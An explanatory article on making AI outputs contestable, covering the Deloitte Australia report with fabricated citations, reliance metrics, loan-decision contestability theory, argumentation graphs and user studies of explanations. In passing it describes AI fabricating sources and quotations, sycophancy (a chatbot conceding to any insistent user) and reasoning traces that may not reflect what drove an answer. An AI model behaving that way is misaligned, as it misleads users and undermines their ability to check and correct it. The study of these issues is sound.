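# Inspectable AI reasoning and people's ability to contest AI outputs

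## What productive disagreement with an AI system requires

Inspectable AI reasoning is material that developers and operators of AI systems provide so that people can see how a system reached an output. It includes the working that a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes out before it answers, summaries of that working, explanations, lists of sources, confidence figures and logs. One reason to provide it is that people who can see the reasoning can object when it is wrong. The wider aim is to make decision systems contestable, meaning that people can challenge an output and get someone to reconsider it and, if it is wrong, change it.

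A successful objection takes five steps. The person notices a possible error, locates it, and states an objection. The objection then gets a response that depends on its merit, and someone corrects the output. Help with one step can be useless for the next, so it is worth following a real objection through all five.

### One objection, from doubt to correction

In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered an A$440,000 review of automated welfare penalties to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He told reporters that either an AI had invented it or it was "the world's best kept secret",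 according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Rudge noticed the problem because he knew Crawford's work. Nothing on the page would have alerted a reader who didn't, and the original version did not disclose any use of AI.

Locating the error was then fairly easy, because anyone can check whether a cited book exists. Rudge found up to 20 errors, including a made-up quotation from a federal judge, which he thought more serious because the report was effectively an audit of the department's legal compliance. He could not check for another kind of error. Jacobs reports in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that Deloitte's technical team used tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the welfare system's code could be mapped to the compliance rules. Only the revised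 version mentioned this, on page 58, so a reader of the original had nowhere to look for errors the model might have made in the mapping.

Rudge took his objection to the media. Deloitte reviewed the document and confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect, but it did not answer when The Associated Press asked whether AI had generated the errors. A response depends on the merit of an objection only if it would have been different had the objection been mistaken. Deloitte's review seems to meet this test, since someone checked the references. A refund paid only to quiet the press would not meet it, and neither would a concession from a chatbot that gives in to any user who insists, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

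The correction was partial. The revised version dropped the judge's quotation and the fictitious works, the reference list shrank from 141 items to 127, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department left the recommendations unchanged and maintained that the substance of the review stood. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. The two positions are closer than they sound, because false citations don't make the recommendations wrong, and removing them doesn't show that the analysis of the code was sound.

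### The user and the decision subject

Rudge was an outsider who happened to have the right expertise, but most objections have to come from people closer to the output. One is the user, who decides with the AI's advice, such as a loan officer looking at a credit score or a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines this "human-in-the-loop" as a decision-maker who keeps the discretion to override the AI's initial recommendation. The other is the decision subject, the person the decision concerns, such as a loan applicant, a patient or a welfare claimant whose payment stops. Sometimes one person is both, as when somebody asks a chatbot about their own tax return.

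A user of an AI system objects before the decision is final and can often correct it by overriding the system. Users also see many cases, so they may learn where the system tends to fail. The person the decision is about usually sees only one case, after the decision has been made, and needs someone else to act.

Scholars' definitions of contestability for decision subjects reflect that dependence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it as the provision of information that a decision subject, assumed to be a layperson, can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". The definition includes "as a basis" because whether the demand succeeds also depends on background conditions such as the law. The paper contrasts this with a broader account from 2023 by Alfrink and colleagues, who require a procedure through which a human can intervene.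 Of the five steps, the narrow definition covers those up to stating the objection, while the broad one also includes the response and the correction. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes objections to the predictions behind a decision from objections to the ethical principles the decision is meant to serve.

### What there is to inspect

Six kinds of record come up repeatedly in research and in products, and they support different objections.

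| Record | What it is | What a person could object to |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text a language model generates before its final answer | A false premise, or a step that does not follow |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened rewriting of the trace, which several providers show in place of the trace | The same, provided the faulty step survived the shortening |
| Post-hoc explanation | A justification that a system or a person writes once the answer is fixed | A reason that is untrue or does not apply to the case |
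| Sources | The documents or passages that an answer cites | A source that does not exist or does not support the claim |
| Confidence figure | A probability for the answer, or for each possible answer | Nothing in particular; a low figure only suggests where to look harder |
| Audit trail | A time-ordered record of inputs, model versions, actions and approvals | A wrong input, an outdated model, a missing approval |

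Some explanations contain no words. One form of support listed in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a heatmap that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction.

The people who use an AI system and the people it helps make decisions about rarely see the same records. A chatbot user may see a summary and some sources, and a loan officer may see a probability with a few reasons. The loan applicant is the person most likely to know that the income figure in the file is wrong, but may receive only a short post-hoc explanation while the audit trail stays with the lender.

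The records also serve different steps. A confidence figure can prompt someone to notice a problem but doesn't help them locate it. Sources are good for locating errors of the kind Rudge found. An audit trail may contain no reasons, but an investigator can use it to establish which input or model version produced a bad output, and so what needs correcting. Traces look like the richest material for locating an error, with the serious complication that a trace may not reflect what determined the model's answer. Even a complete record doesn't oblige anyone to respond.

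### Counting good and bad disagreement

To find out whether a display helps, researchers need to count both missed objections and mistaken ones. A missed objection is overreliance, or accepting a wrong AI output, and a mistaken one is underreliance, or rejecting a right output. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both as rates, using only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Overreliance is the fraction of wrong AI answers to which the user switches, and underreliance is the fraction of right ones to which the user does not switch.

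That restriction exists because agreement alone is poor evidence of judgment. In their review of experimental measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a user will perform well simply by following every suggestion from an accurate system. If the user and the system gave the same answer from the start, nobody can tell whether the user evaluated the advice. In most of the experiments they reviewed, people therefore answer alone, then see the AI's advice, and then can revise their answer.

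Discrimination, the ability to accept right outputs more often than wrong ones, matters most for contesting outputs. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, express it as the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that acceptance is unrelated to correctness. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, similarly separate how often people rely on the AI from how well they choose when to rely on it, and measure the latter in payoffs. Their reliance level is the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Their "discrimination loss" is the payoff a person loses by following the AI on the wrong occasions, compared with an ideal decision-maker who follows it equally often but picks the best occasions.

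Cohen and colleagues define error recovery as both rejecting the AI's wrong answer and selecting the right one. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but with five options, someone may rightly distrust the AI's choice and still choose another wrong answer.

All these measures grade people by outcomes, which can be unfair. If a user accepts a wrong answer from a system that is nearly always right on such questions, it counts as overreliance even though accepting the answer was sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes this outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when people defer to an AI they can expect to outperform them. The difference matters less over many cases, because luck averages out and the results reflect the person's acceptance rates.

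Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A reader with no special display accepts 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The reader therefore accepts 42 right answers and rejects 12 wrong ones, making 54 correct judgments.

Display P is only persuasive. It raises both acceptance rates to 80%, so the reader accepts 56 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, for 62 correct judgments. Display D helps the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It raises acceptance of right answers to 80% and lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 40%, so the reader accepts 56 right answers and rejects 18 wrong ones, for 74 correct judgments. The table also shows this calculation for AIs that are right 50 and 90 times in 100.

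| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments (70 right) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong (70 right) | Correct judgments (50 right) | Correct judgments (90 right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60% | 60% | 54 | 30% | 50 | 58 |
| Display P | 80% | 80% | 62 | 30% | 50 | 74 |
| Display D | 80% | 40% | 74 | about 18% | 70 | 78 |

P's reader is no better at telling right from wrong, but an experimenter who tested P at 70% accuracy and looked only at the share of correct judgments would report an improvement of eight points. The ratio that Bo and colleagues use stays at 1 (it is 2 for D), and 30% of what the reader accepts is still wrong. The reader now accepts 24 errors, up from 18.

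The gain comes entirely from the AI being right more often than not. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general formula. If a fraction *p* of the AI's answers are right and the reader accepts a fraction *a* of all answers without regard to correctness, the expected fraction of correct judgments is

(1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *a*.

At *p* = 0.7, every ten-point rise in acceptance adds four correct judgments per hundred. At *p* = 0.5 it adds none, and below that it reduces the number of correct judgments. At *p* = 0.9 it adds eight. P then comes within four judgments of D, even though P's reader accepts twice as many of the wrong answers.

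The AI accuracy that experimenters choose can determine whether a merely persuasive display looks helpful, and it varies between studies. Bo and colleagues gave right and wrong advice equally often, and they warn that this does not represent the model's real performance. Cohen and colleagues picked their questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. The two AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* were right 71% and 64% of the time. An accuracy of 50% is the cleanest test of whether people can tell right advice from wrong, and it gives researchers plenty of errors to observe. But it represents ordinary use poorly, and people may become warier than usual when half of what they read is wrong.

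A reader who accepted all 100 answers without checking them would get 70 right, which beats the 62 that P's reader gets. Schoeffer and colleagues show more generally that people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can never be expected to do better than the AI alone. D's reader does better than the AI here, with 74 right, but at the same acceptance rates would lose that advantage once the AI was right more than 75% of the time. At 90%, D's reader would catch 6 of the 10 errors but also reject 18 right answers.

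Disagreement is productive when it corrects errors without discarding right answers, and keeping the right answers gets harder as systems improve. The harm done by a mistaken objection depends on what happens next. If the objection simply overrides the AI's answer, the right answer is lost, but if it goes to someone who checks it on its merits, only the time spent checking is lost.

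## Arguments about what an explanation must contain to support an objection

An objection has to give whoever checks it a reason to think the output is wrong. Theorists disagree about whether AI systems' explanations can supply that reason, and the example of a loan refusal shows where they differ.

The refusal comes from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. The researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, on a public data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, 700 labelled good risks and 300 bad. They then looked for the refused applicant who was closest to approval. This person had asked to borrow 1,344, and the model would have approved the loan if they had asked for 1,382.

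Asking for more money should not make a borrower safer, so something has gone wrong. But the paper argues that the applicant does not yet have sufficient grounds to overturn the refusal.

### Four levels of error

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. The "normatively correct" decision approves exactly those people, but nobody can observe repayment in advance, so the bank sets a threshold, τ, for the chance of repayment. The "epistemically correct" decision approves an applicant when *p*(*x*) > τ, where *p*(*x*) is the true chance of repayment among people with features *x*, such as age, salary and amount requested. The bank has only a model's estimate of *p*, called *q*, and a file that may contain mistakes. Its actual decision compares *q* with τ using that file.

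The paper defines four levels of contestability by the gaps between these decisions.

| Level | Formal condition | What it means for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The actual decision does not match the true outcome | The applicant would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The actual decision differs from the one that *p* and the true features warrant | The applicant's true chance of repaying was above τ |
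| "Somewhere" contestability | For some case *x*′ within a small distance ε of the file, *q* and *p* lead to different decisions | The model decides wrongly about somebody very similar |
| Local inaccuracy | For some *x*′ within ε of the file, *q*(*x*′) ≠ *p*(*x*′) | The model's estimate is off for somebody very similar |

Errors at higher levels give stronger grounds for reversal. If the file is accurate, an epistemic error implies a "somewhere" error, which implies a local inaccuracy, but the reverse does not hold. A normative error can occur without the others, because someone with a 20% chance of repaying may still repay, and then even a perfect model will have refused the wrong person.

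The statement about 1,382 is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. By itself, it only describes the model. To object, the applicant has to add an intuition, for instance that two people whose requested amounts differ by 38 should get the same decision. If that is right, the model decides wrongly about one of them, but the error could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the applicant's rejection.

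A toy case shows that this can happen. Suppose each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and τ is 0.5. The model's estimate is twice the score up to 0.5 and falls towards zero above that. The model refuses an applicant who scores 0.20 but would approve one who scores 0.26, with an estimate of 0.52. The bank should refuse both, so the intuition that they deserve the same decision is correct but doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

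Other kinds of explanation do no better in the paper's analysis. LIME, a widely used method, fits a straight-line approximation to the model's estimates around one case and reports a weight for each feature. For our applicant, the amount requested got a positive weight of 0.0614, which conflicts with the intuition that larger loans are riskier. If the line fits the model closely enough, this conflict proves that the estimate is wrong somewhere nearby, but not that any decision is wrong. In the toy case, the estimate falls as the score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which is the wrong direction, yet the model correctly approves everyone in that range.

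The argument is weakest on anchors, which are sets of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision. An anchor might show that one type of checking account plus a long loan term leads to refusal. Suppose the applicant has good savings and correctly believes that good savings are sufficient grounds for approving a long loan. Then the refusal is wrong, which is an error at the epistemic level. The paper's counterexample avoids this result by using a person whom the intuitive rule does not cover. Still, an applicant who meets a sufficient condition for approval can object without seeing the anchor, so even here the explanation contributes very little.

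The applicant could also ask whether the bank stands by its approval at 1,382. If it does, it has to withdraw the refusal. The bank can easily say the approval was wrong, because nobody applied for 1,382. That would be harder if a real customer had received the money. The paper accepts that real applicants with different outcomes could reasonably be used for comparison, but notes that showing them raises privacy problems.

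### Evidence about the applicant's own case

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can reach the higher levels. The most technical is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models with about the same accuracy disagree about a particular person. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so the same data and procedure can produce many such models.

Imagine that the bank trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse our applicant and 30 approve. If approval is the right decision, 70 models are wrong. If refusal is right, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of deciding this case wrongly. In general,

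probability of an epistemic error ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse).

Unlike the counterfactual, the split among models concerns the applicant's own file, which is why it bears on epistemic contestability. But the 30% is the chance, before a model is chosen, of drawing one that would approve the applicant, not the probability that this refusal is wrong. It would be the same for an approved applicant with the same split. The refusal is wrong only if approval was right, and a 70–30 majority of reasonably good models is some evidence that it wasn't. The applicant can fairly claim that an arbitrary choice may have settled the outcome, which is a good reason to review the decision but a weaker reason to reverse it automatically. Even if the models agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, since models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

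A loan officer could also use disagreement between models. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposes showing people the explanation from an equally good model that made the opposite prediction, to reduce overreliance.

Wrong feature values are a simpler ground for an objection. If the applicant proves that the file is mistaken, and the model approves the corrected file, the refusal is epistemically wrong, provided the model itself is right. The paper defends this premise by arguing that a bank can't easily deny it without questioning the tool it relies on. The premise is awkward in our applicant's case. If a clerk had typed 1,344 instead of the requested 1,382, correcting the error would win the loan, but only because of behaviour that suggests the model is defective.

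The last kind is overruling evidence, relevant facts missing from the model's inputs, such as a new employment contract. The paper proves that basing ideal predictions on more features does not increase normative errors on average. The proof assumes that the extra feature is available for everyone, but real applicants volunteer only what helps them. The bank also usually lacks a model that can weigh the new fact, so the two sides end up negotiating.

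The paper recommends openness to such evidence especially where a model predicts poorly, as its own demonstration model does. The decision tree classified 68% of test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. It was built as an example of an overfitted model, so its results are not evidence about real credit scoring. But a person refused by such a model would have a stronger argument from its poor accuracy than from any explanation of the individual decision.

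### What a counterfactual can miss

How much an applicant must prove depends on what the objection is for. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes a triggering standard, which requires enough evidence to start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. It adopts the triggering standard. Our applicant has a fairly strong case under that standard, because the model gives opposite answers to two nearly identical requests and there is a serious possibility that the refusal is the mistake. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from this difference in standards.

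The paper on counterfactuals still reaches a pessimistic conclusion, because an applicant may receive the wrong counterfactual. It distinguishes contesting, which aims to alter a past decision, from recourse, which means learning what to change to get a better decision next time. "Ask for 38 more" is excellent recourse advice, but it helps with contesting only because it happens to be absurd. Recourse needs features the person can change, while many objections concern features the bank should not use and the person cannot change, such as race or age.

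Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. In the paper's example, an employer would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he had been white. A program that reports only the smallest change might include the experience and leave out the race. Checking one attribute at a time isn't enough either, because a model might accept white men but reject both white women and non-white men. Two suspect yes-or-no features give three combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023. A lender that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can pick the harmless ones.

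Some errors lie outside the model's logic. The paper describes a bank that refuses a mortgage applicant because of a high debt-to-income ratio, when the ratio is wrong because of a clerical slip, a bad formula or old data. If the same thing happened to our applicant, a counterfactual about debt would expose the mistake, since they could compare it with their own accounts. But the counterfactual they got is about the amount requested, because that was the smallest change that flipped the decision. Showing applicants their files would be cheaper and would not depend on the counterfactual happening to mention the wrong figure.

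Other objections require knowledge that no explanation contains. The paper describes a hypothetical hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, with a counterfactual showing that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable in general because vegan diets often provide too little iron. But this patient has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron, and he can object only if he knows how that condition affects the link between his diet and fatigue.

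The proposed remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker. Unlimited questions would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers cost money, and the paper leaves open how much cost is acceptable.

These arguments concern only information, as does the paper's narrow definition of contestability. Under that definition, an applicant who holds decisive evidence can contest a refusal even if the bank never reads the applicant's letters. Under the broader definition by Alfrink and colleagues, that refusal would not be contestable. Their definition also covers unjust or illegitimate systems, which the narrow account treats as a separate question of whether anyone should use the model at all.

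Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) give a reason to resist that separation in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They argue that contesting a decision requires explanations of why an organisation developed and deployed the system, as well as of its outcomes. Our applicant might reasonably want to know why the bank scores people on the amount they request. The narrow account would leave such questions to experts and auditors, partly because laypeople lack the statistical training to assess a whole model. That reason may hold for accuracy, but it is less convincing for fairness, because the applicant may understand what is wrong with a criterion without statistical training.

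### When the AI has seen more, and when it judges differently

A loan officer may disagree with the AI before any refusal goes out. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of that situation. Its main example is a doctor, but the set-up also applies to lending.

Suppose an officer and an AI each assess whether an applicant will default. There are two kinds of evidence, payment history and employment history. One is critical, meaning it reveals exactly whether the applicant will default, and the other is noise. Neither the officer nor the AI knows for certain which is which. Each has an attention skill, the probability of spotting a warning sign that is there, and a comprehension skill, the probability of picking the critical kind of evidence. Neither ever sees a warning sign that isn't there. Each favours refusal only after finding a warning sign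 in the evidence it takes to be critical.

The officer might rely on payment history, find it clean and want to approve, although she has noticed a career break. If the AI recommends refusal, it may have detected a missed payment that she overlooked, which Li and colleagues call an attention difference. Or it may have detected no missed payment either and relied on the career break, which they call a comprehension difference.

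If the AI shows its reasons, she can tell these apart. A missed payment always changes her mind, since it appears in the evidence she already considers decisive. She can also look it up, and *In Search of Verifiability* treats that kind of checking as the main use of an explanation. A comprehension difference changes her mind only if her comprehension skill is at or below a threshold, which rises with the AI's skill. In the simplest case, where warning signs are equally common in both kinds of evidence and at least one party never misses any, the threshold equals the AI's comprehension skill, so she defers only to an AI that comprehends the evidence at least as well as she does.

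If the AI gives no reasons, she has to guess why it disagrees. Her estimate becomes a weighted average:

Pr(default) = Pr(attention difference) × Pr(default given an attention difference) + Pr(comprehension difference) × Pr(default given a comprehension difference).

Li and colleagues plot one figure using a 24.7% default rate and a 23% chance that the noise contains a warning sign. The human spots 81.9% of warning signs and the AI spots 91.6%, and the AI picks the critical evidence 77.5% of the time. If we assume our officer has a comprehension skill of 82%, slightly better than the AI's, Bayes' rule gives these estimates.

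| What the officer has to go on | Her estimate that the applicant will default |
|---|---|
| Her own review | 24% |
| The AI recommends refusal and shows that it relied on the career break | 46% |
| The AI recommends refusal without reasons | 54% |
| The AI shows a missed payment | 100% |

When the AI gives no reasons, she thinks there is about a 15% chance that she overlooked a missed payment, which is enough to push her estimate past one half. She therefore refuses the loan, but she would approve it if the AI revealed that it had relied on the career break. The paper's central result is that hiding reasons can make an AI more persuasive. The effect is larger for less attentive officers, who have more reason to suspect that they missed something.

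Greater persuasion usually means less accuracy. An officer who only wants to be right can't do worse, on average, with more information. Reasons can matter even when she and the AI agree. Suppose the AI recommends approval because of a clean employment history but has also detected a missed payment. An officer with good enough judgment who sees this will switch from approving to refusing, while a bare recommendation to approve would only have confirmed her mistake.

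Li and colleagues find that hiding reasons can improve accuracy when officers care only about looking competent, and some are perfect judges while others are worse than the AI. When the reasons are visible, everyone can see that a disagreement is about judgment. Following the AI then marks an officer as one of the weaker ones, so weak officers ignore good advice. When the reasons are hidden, even the best officers follow the AI, so following it no longer makes an officer look weak. Accuracy improves if enough officers are weak. Li and colleagues note that the benefit may vanish if someone audits the decisions afterwards, because weak officers can then no longer pass for strong ones by resisting the AI.

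The whole result also depends on the assumption that nobody sees warning signs that aren't there, though it still holds if false alarms are rare. If all the errors in observation are false alarms, the result reverses and hiding reasons makes the AI less persuasive. This matters for language models, which can invent a missed payment just as easily as they can invent a book. The officer needs to know the model's reason in order to check whether it is true.

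The distinction has some indirect support. Li and colleagues cite Lebovitz and colleagues (2022), who found that radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main difficulty is spotting a nodule, than for breast imaging, where more depends on interpretation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

A more basic limitation is that the model assumes there is a right answer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that people may legitimately rank values differently, so they can disagree without anyone having made an error. It recommends inquiry for uncertain facts, deliberation for competing proposals and possibly negotiation for conflicting interests. For example, an officer might accept that career breaks predict default and still think it wrong to penalise parents for them, a disagreement that better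 attention or comprehension would not resolve.

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant whom a lender refuses for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". Knowing these reasons does not enable her to challenge whether the decision was correct, because she also needs a standard to judge it against.

Henin and Le Métayer distinguish explanation from justification. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), they argue that explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and that the key requirements are justifiability and contestability. In Tajouri and colleagues' version of the distinction, an explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. For example, a bank explains a loan refusal by tracing the applicant's path through the decision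 tree, and justifies it by citing a norm, such as lending only to people in continuous employment.

Asking the bank for a justification gives the applicant a stronger objection than the counterfactual alone, which could not show which of the two decisions was wrong. No sensible lending policy would have a bank refuse someone a loan of 1,344 and offer the same person 1,382, so the bank must either defend a very odd norm or find another one.

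A decision-maker can easily find another justification. The bank could say that its policy is to refuse anyone whose estimated chance of repayment falls below τ, and every refusal the model makes will satisfy that policy. It could also cite the applicant's career break after the fact, though the tree never used it. Kenji's employer could truthfully say that it prefers experienced candidates, and he would never learn that his race also made the difference. A justification therefore needs to come with a faithful explanation showing that the stated norm governed the case. *Record Sufficiency* asks for records of both, with evidence to show how a decision arose and a rule and an authority to show why it holds.

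The norms also have to be specific enough to apply to a single case. Henin and Le Métayer built a tool, Algocate, that uses norms to produce evidence for and against a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* objects that Algocate requires a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength, which few organisations could supply.

### Contesting a decision as a graph of arguments

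Researchers in computational argumentation accept that burden and try to make it manageable. They represent a decision as a set of arguments that attack or support one another, then calculate which conclusions survive. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a basis for contestable systems. A person could contest the output, the reasoning that led to it, or the model as a whole, but would need to supply grounds. The system would need to explain itself, interact with the challenger, and redress any issue the challenger successfully raises.

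Their example is a lender that refuses anyone without continuous employment and counts every career break as an interruption. An explanation that only lists "career breaks" as an influential feature gives a parent little basis for an objection. If the explanation shows the rule, the parent can object that the rule penalises parental leave, and the lender could respond by adding an exception.

Suppose our applicant's bank used a graph like this. The conclusion "approve the loan" starts with a base score of 0.5, and the bank approves if its final strength exceeds 0.5. The argument "the applicant is employed" supports it with a score of 0.4, and "the applicant has had career breaks" attacks it with a score of 0.6. A standard method called DF-QuAD, which Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, set out along with several alternatives, combines them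 as follows. For each argument, compute

*g* = product of (1 − strength) over its attackers − product of (1 − strength) over its supporters,

where a product with nothing in it equals 1. If *g* is negative, the argument's strength is its base score × (1 + *g*). If *g* is positive, the strength is the base score + (1 − base score) × *g*. For the loan, *g* is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the strength of "approve" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the bank refuses.

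The applicant now adds an argument that the breaks were parental leave and are not evidence about ability to repay. This argument has a base score of 0.8. It lowers the score of the career-break argument from 0.6 to 0.12, which raises the score of "approve" to 0.64. The bank may answer that the applicant has not documented the leave.

| State of the graph | Strength of "career breaks" | Strength of "approve" | Decision |
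|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's original arguments | 0.60 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Applicant adds parental leave (0.8) | 0.12 | 0.64 | Approve |
| Bank replies that the leave is undocumented (0.9) | 0.55 | 0.42 | Refuse |
| Applicant's argument scored at 0.3, with no reply from the bank | 0.42 | 0.49 | Refuse |

This approach is attractive because each objection has a definite target and a visible effect. After the bank's reply, the applicant knows that the dispute depends on a document and can get it, which none of the explanations of the decision tree made possible.

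The last row shows that the same objection succeeds or fails depending on its base score, with the tipping point here at one third. Whoever assigns the scores largely decides the dispute, since nothing in the arithmetic tests whether an objection is good. The same difficulty arises in Yin and colleagues' contestability problem, which is how to change the weights on the links between arguments so that a conclusion reaches a desired strength. For instance, halving the weight of the career-break attack raises "approve" from 0.40 to 0.55. Letting users change the weights suits film recommendations, one of the paper's applications, because users are the authority on their own taste. A loan applicant with the same control would approve their own loan, so somebody independent has to judge how much weight each argument deserves.

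A graph also helps only if it determines the decision. If it only approximates a separate model, an applicant can win the argument without changing the refusal, which is why Leofante and colleagues ask for both faithful explanations and a way to change the model's behaviour. In their position paper, they acknowledge that complete systems of this kind would take considerable engineering. Yin and colleagues' experiments on synthetic graphs show that the calculations work, but not whether people can use them to correct real decisions.

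## Experiments with explanations of classifier predictions

Before chatbots wrote out their reasoning, researchers spent years testing whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Most of these experiments used classifiers, models that choose a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. Participants saw the model's suggested label with an explanation, usually of one of two kinds. Highlights or charts marked the words or features that counted most towards the label, while written rationales argued for it in a sentence or two.

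In early studies, people who saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation did better than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed these studies and found that the AI alone had usually done better still. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI.

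### A test with people and AI equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online, of whom about 100 completed each condition. Some participants classified 50 reviews, of either beer or books, as positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of each set, while pilot participants scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. Other participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and pilot participants 67%.

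Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations covered either the suggested answer alone or the AI's top two answers. An "adaptive" type covered the top two only when the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, the highlights came from either LIME (the approximation method in the loan example) or a researcher who picked out a convincing phrase. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote all the rationales, arguing for the wrong options in the same tone as for the right ones.

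On the beer reviews, participants working alone scored 82%. With the AI's suggestion and confidence figure they scored 89%, higher than either participants or the AI scored alone. Adding highlights for the suggested answer did not change the score significantly (88%). On all three tasks, adding an explanation, even one written by a person, did not raise scores significantly above those with the suggestion and confidence figure alone.

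The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. This made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. The loss is hard to see in the average because the AI got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right, so a gain of one percentage point on those cancels a loss of about five points on the other eight.

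The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the suggested answer there improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to distrust it. 30% of them reported mostly ignoring it. The finding about wrong suggestions also rests on few items, since everyone saw the same eight beer reviews or seven LSAT questions that the AI got wrong.

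Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the half where it was less confident, but it was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in that half. Disagreeing more often therefore helped only if people could tell which answers were wrong, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Participants still liked the version with human-chosen highlights. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence figure.

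### Making people think before they take the advice

In a sample of the participants' accounts of how they used the AI, only about 5% of those who saw explanations mentioned using them to check its reasoning. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of examining each explanation. As a remedy, they borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine. It interrupts quick judgments at the moment of decision, for instance with a checklist or a compulsory pause.

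The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another. The explanation gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each replacement. It also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful participant could have caught the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

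Two simple designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs made people answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
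| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled error recovery, but people without the AI still did much better on the questions where it was wrong. Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on the questions where it was right, so forcing apparently made people worse at using good advice.

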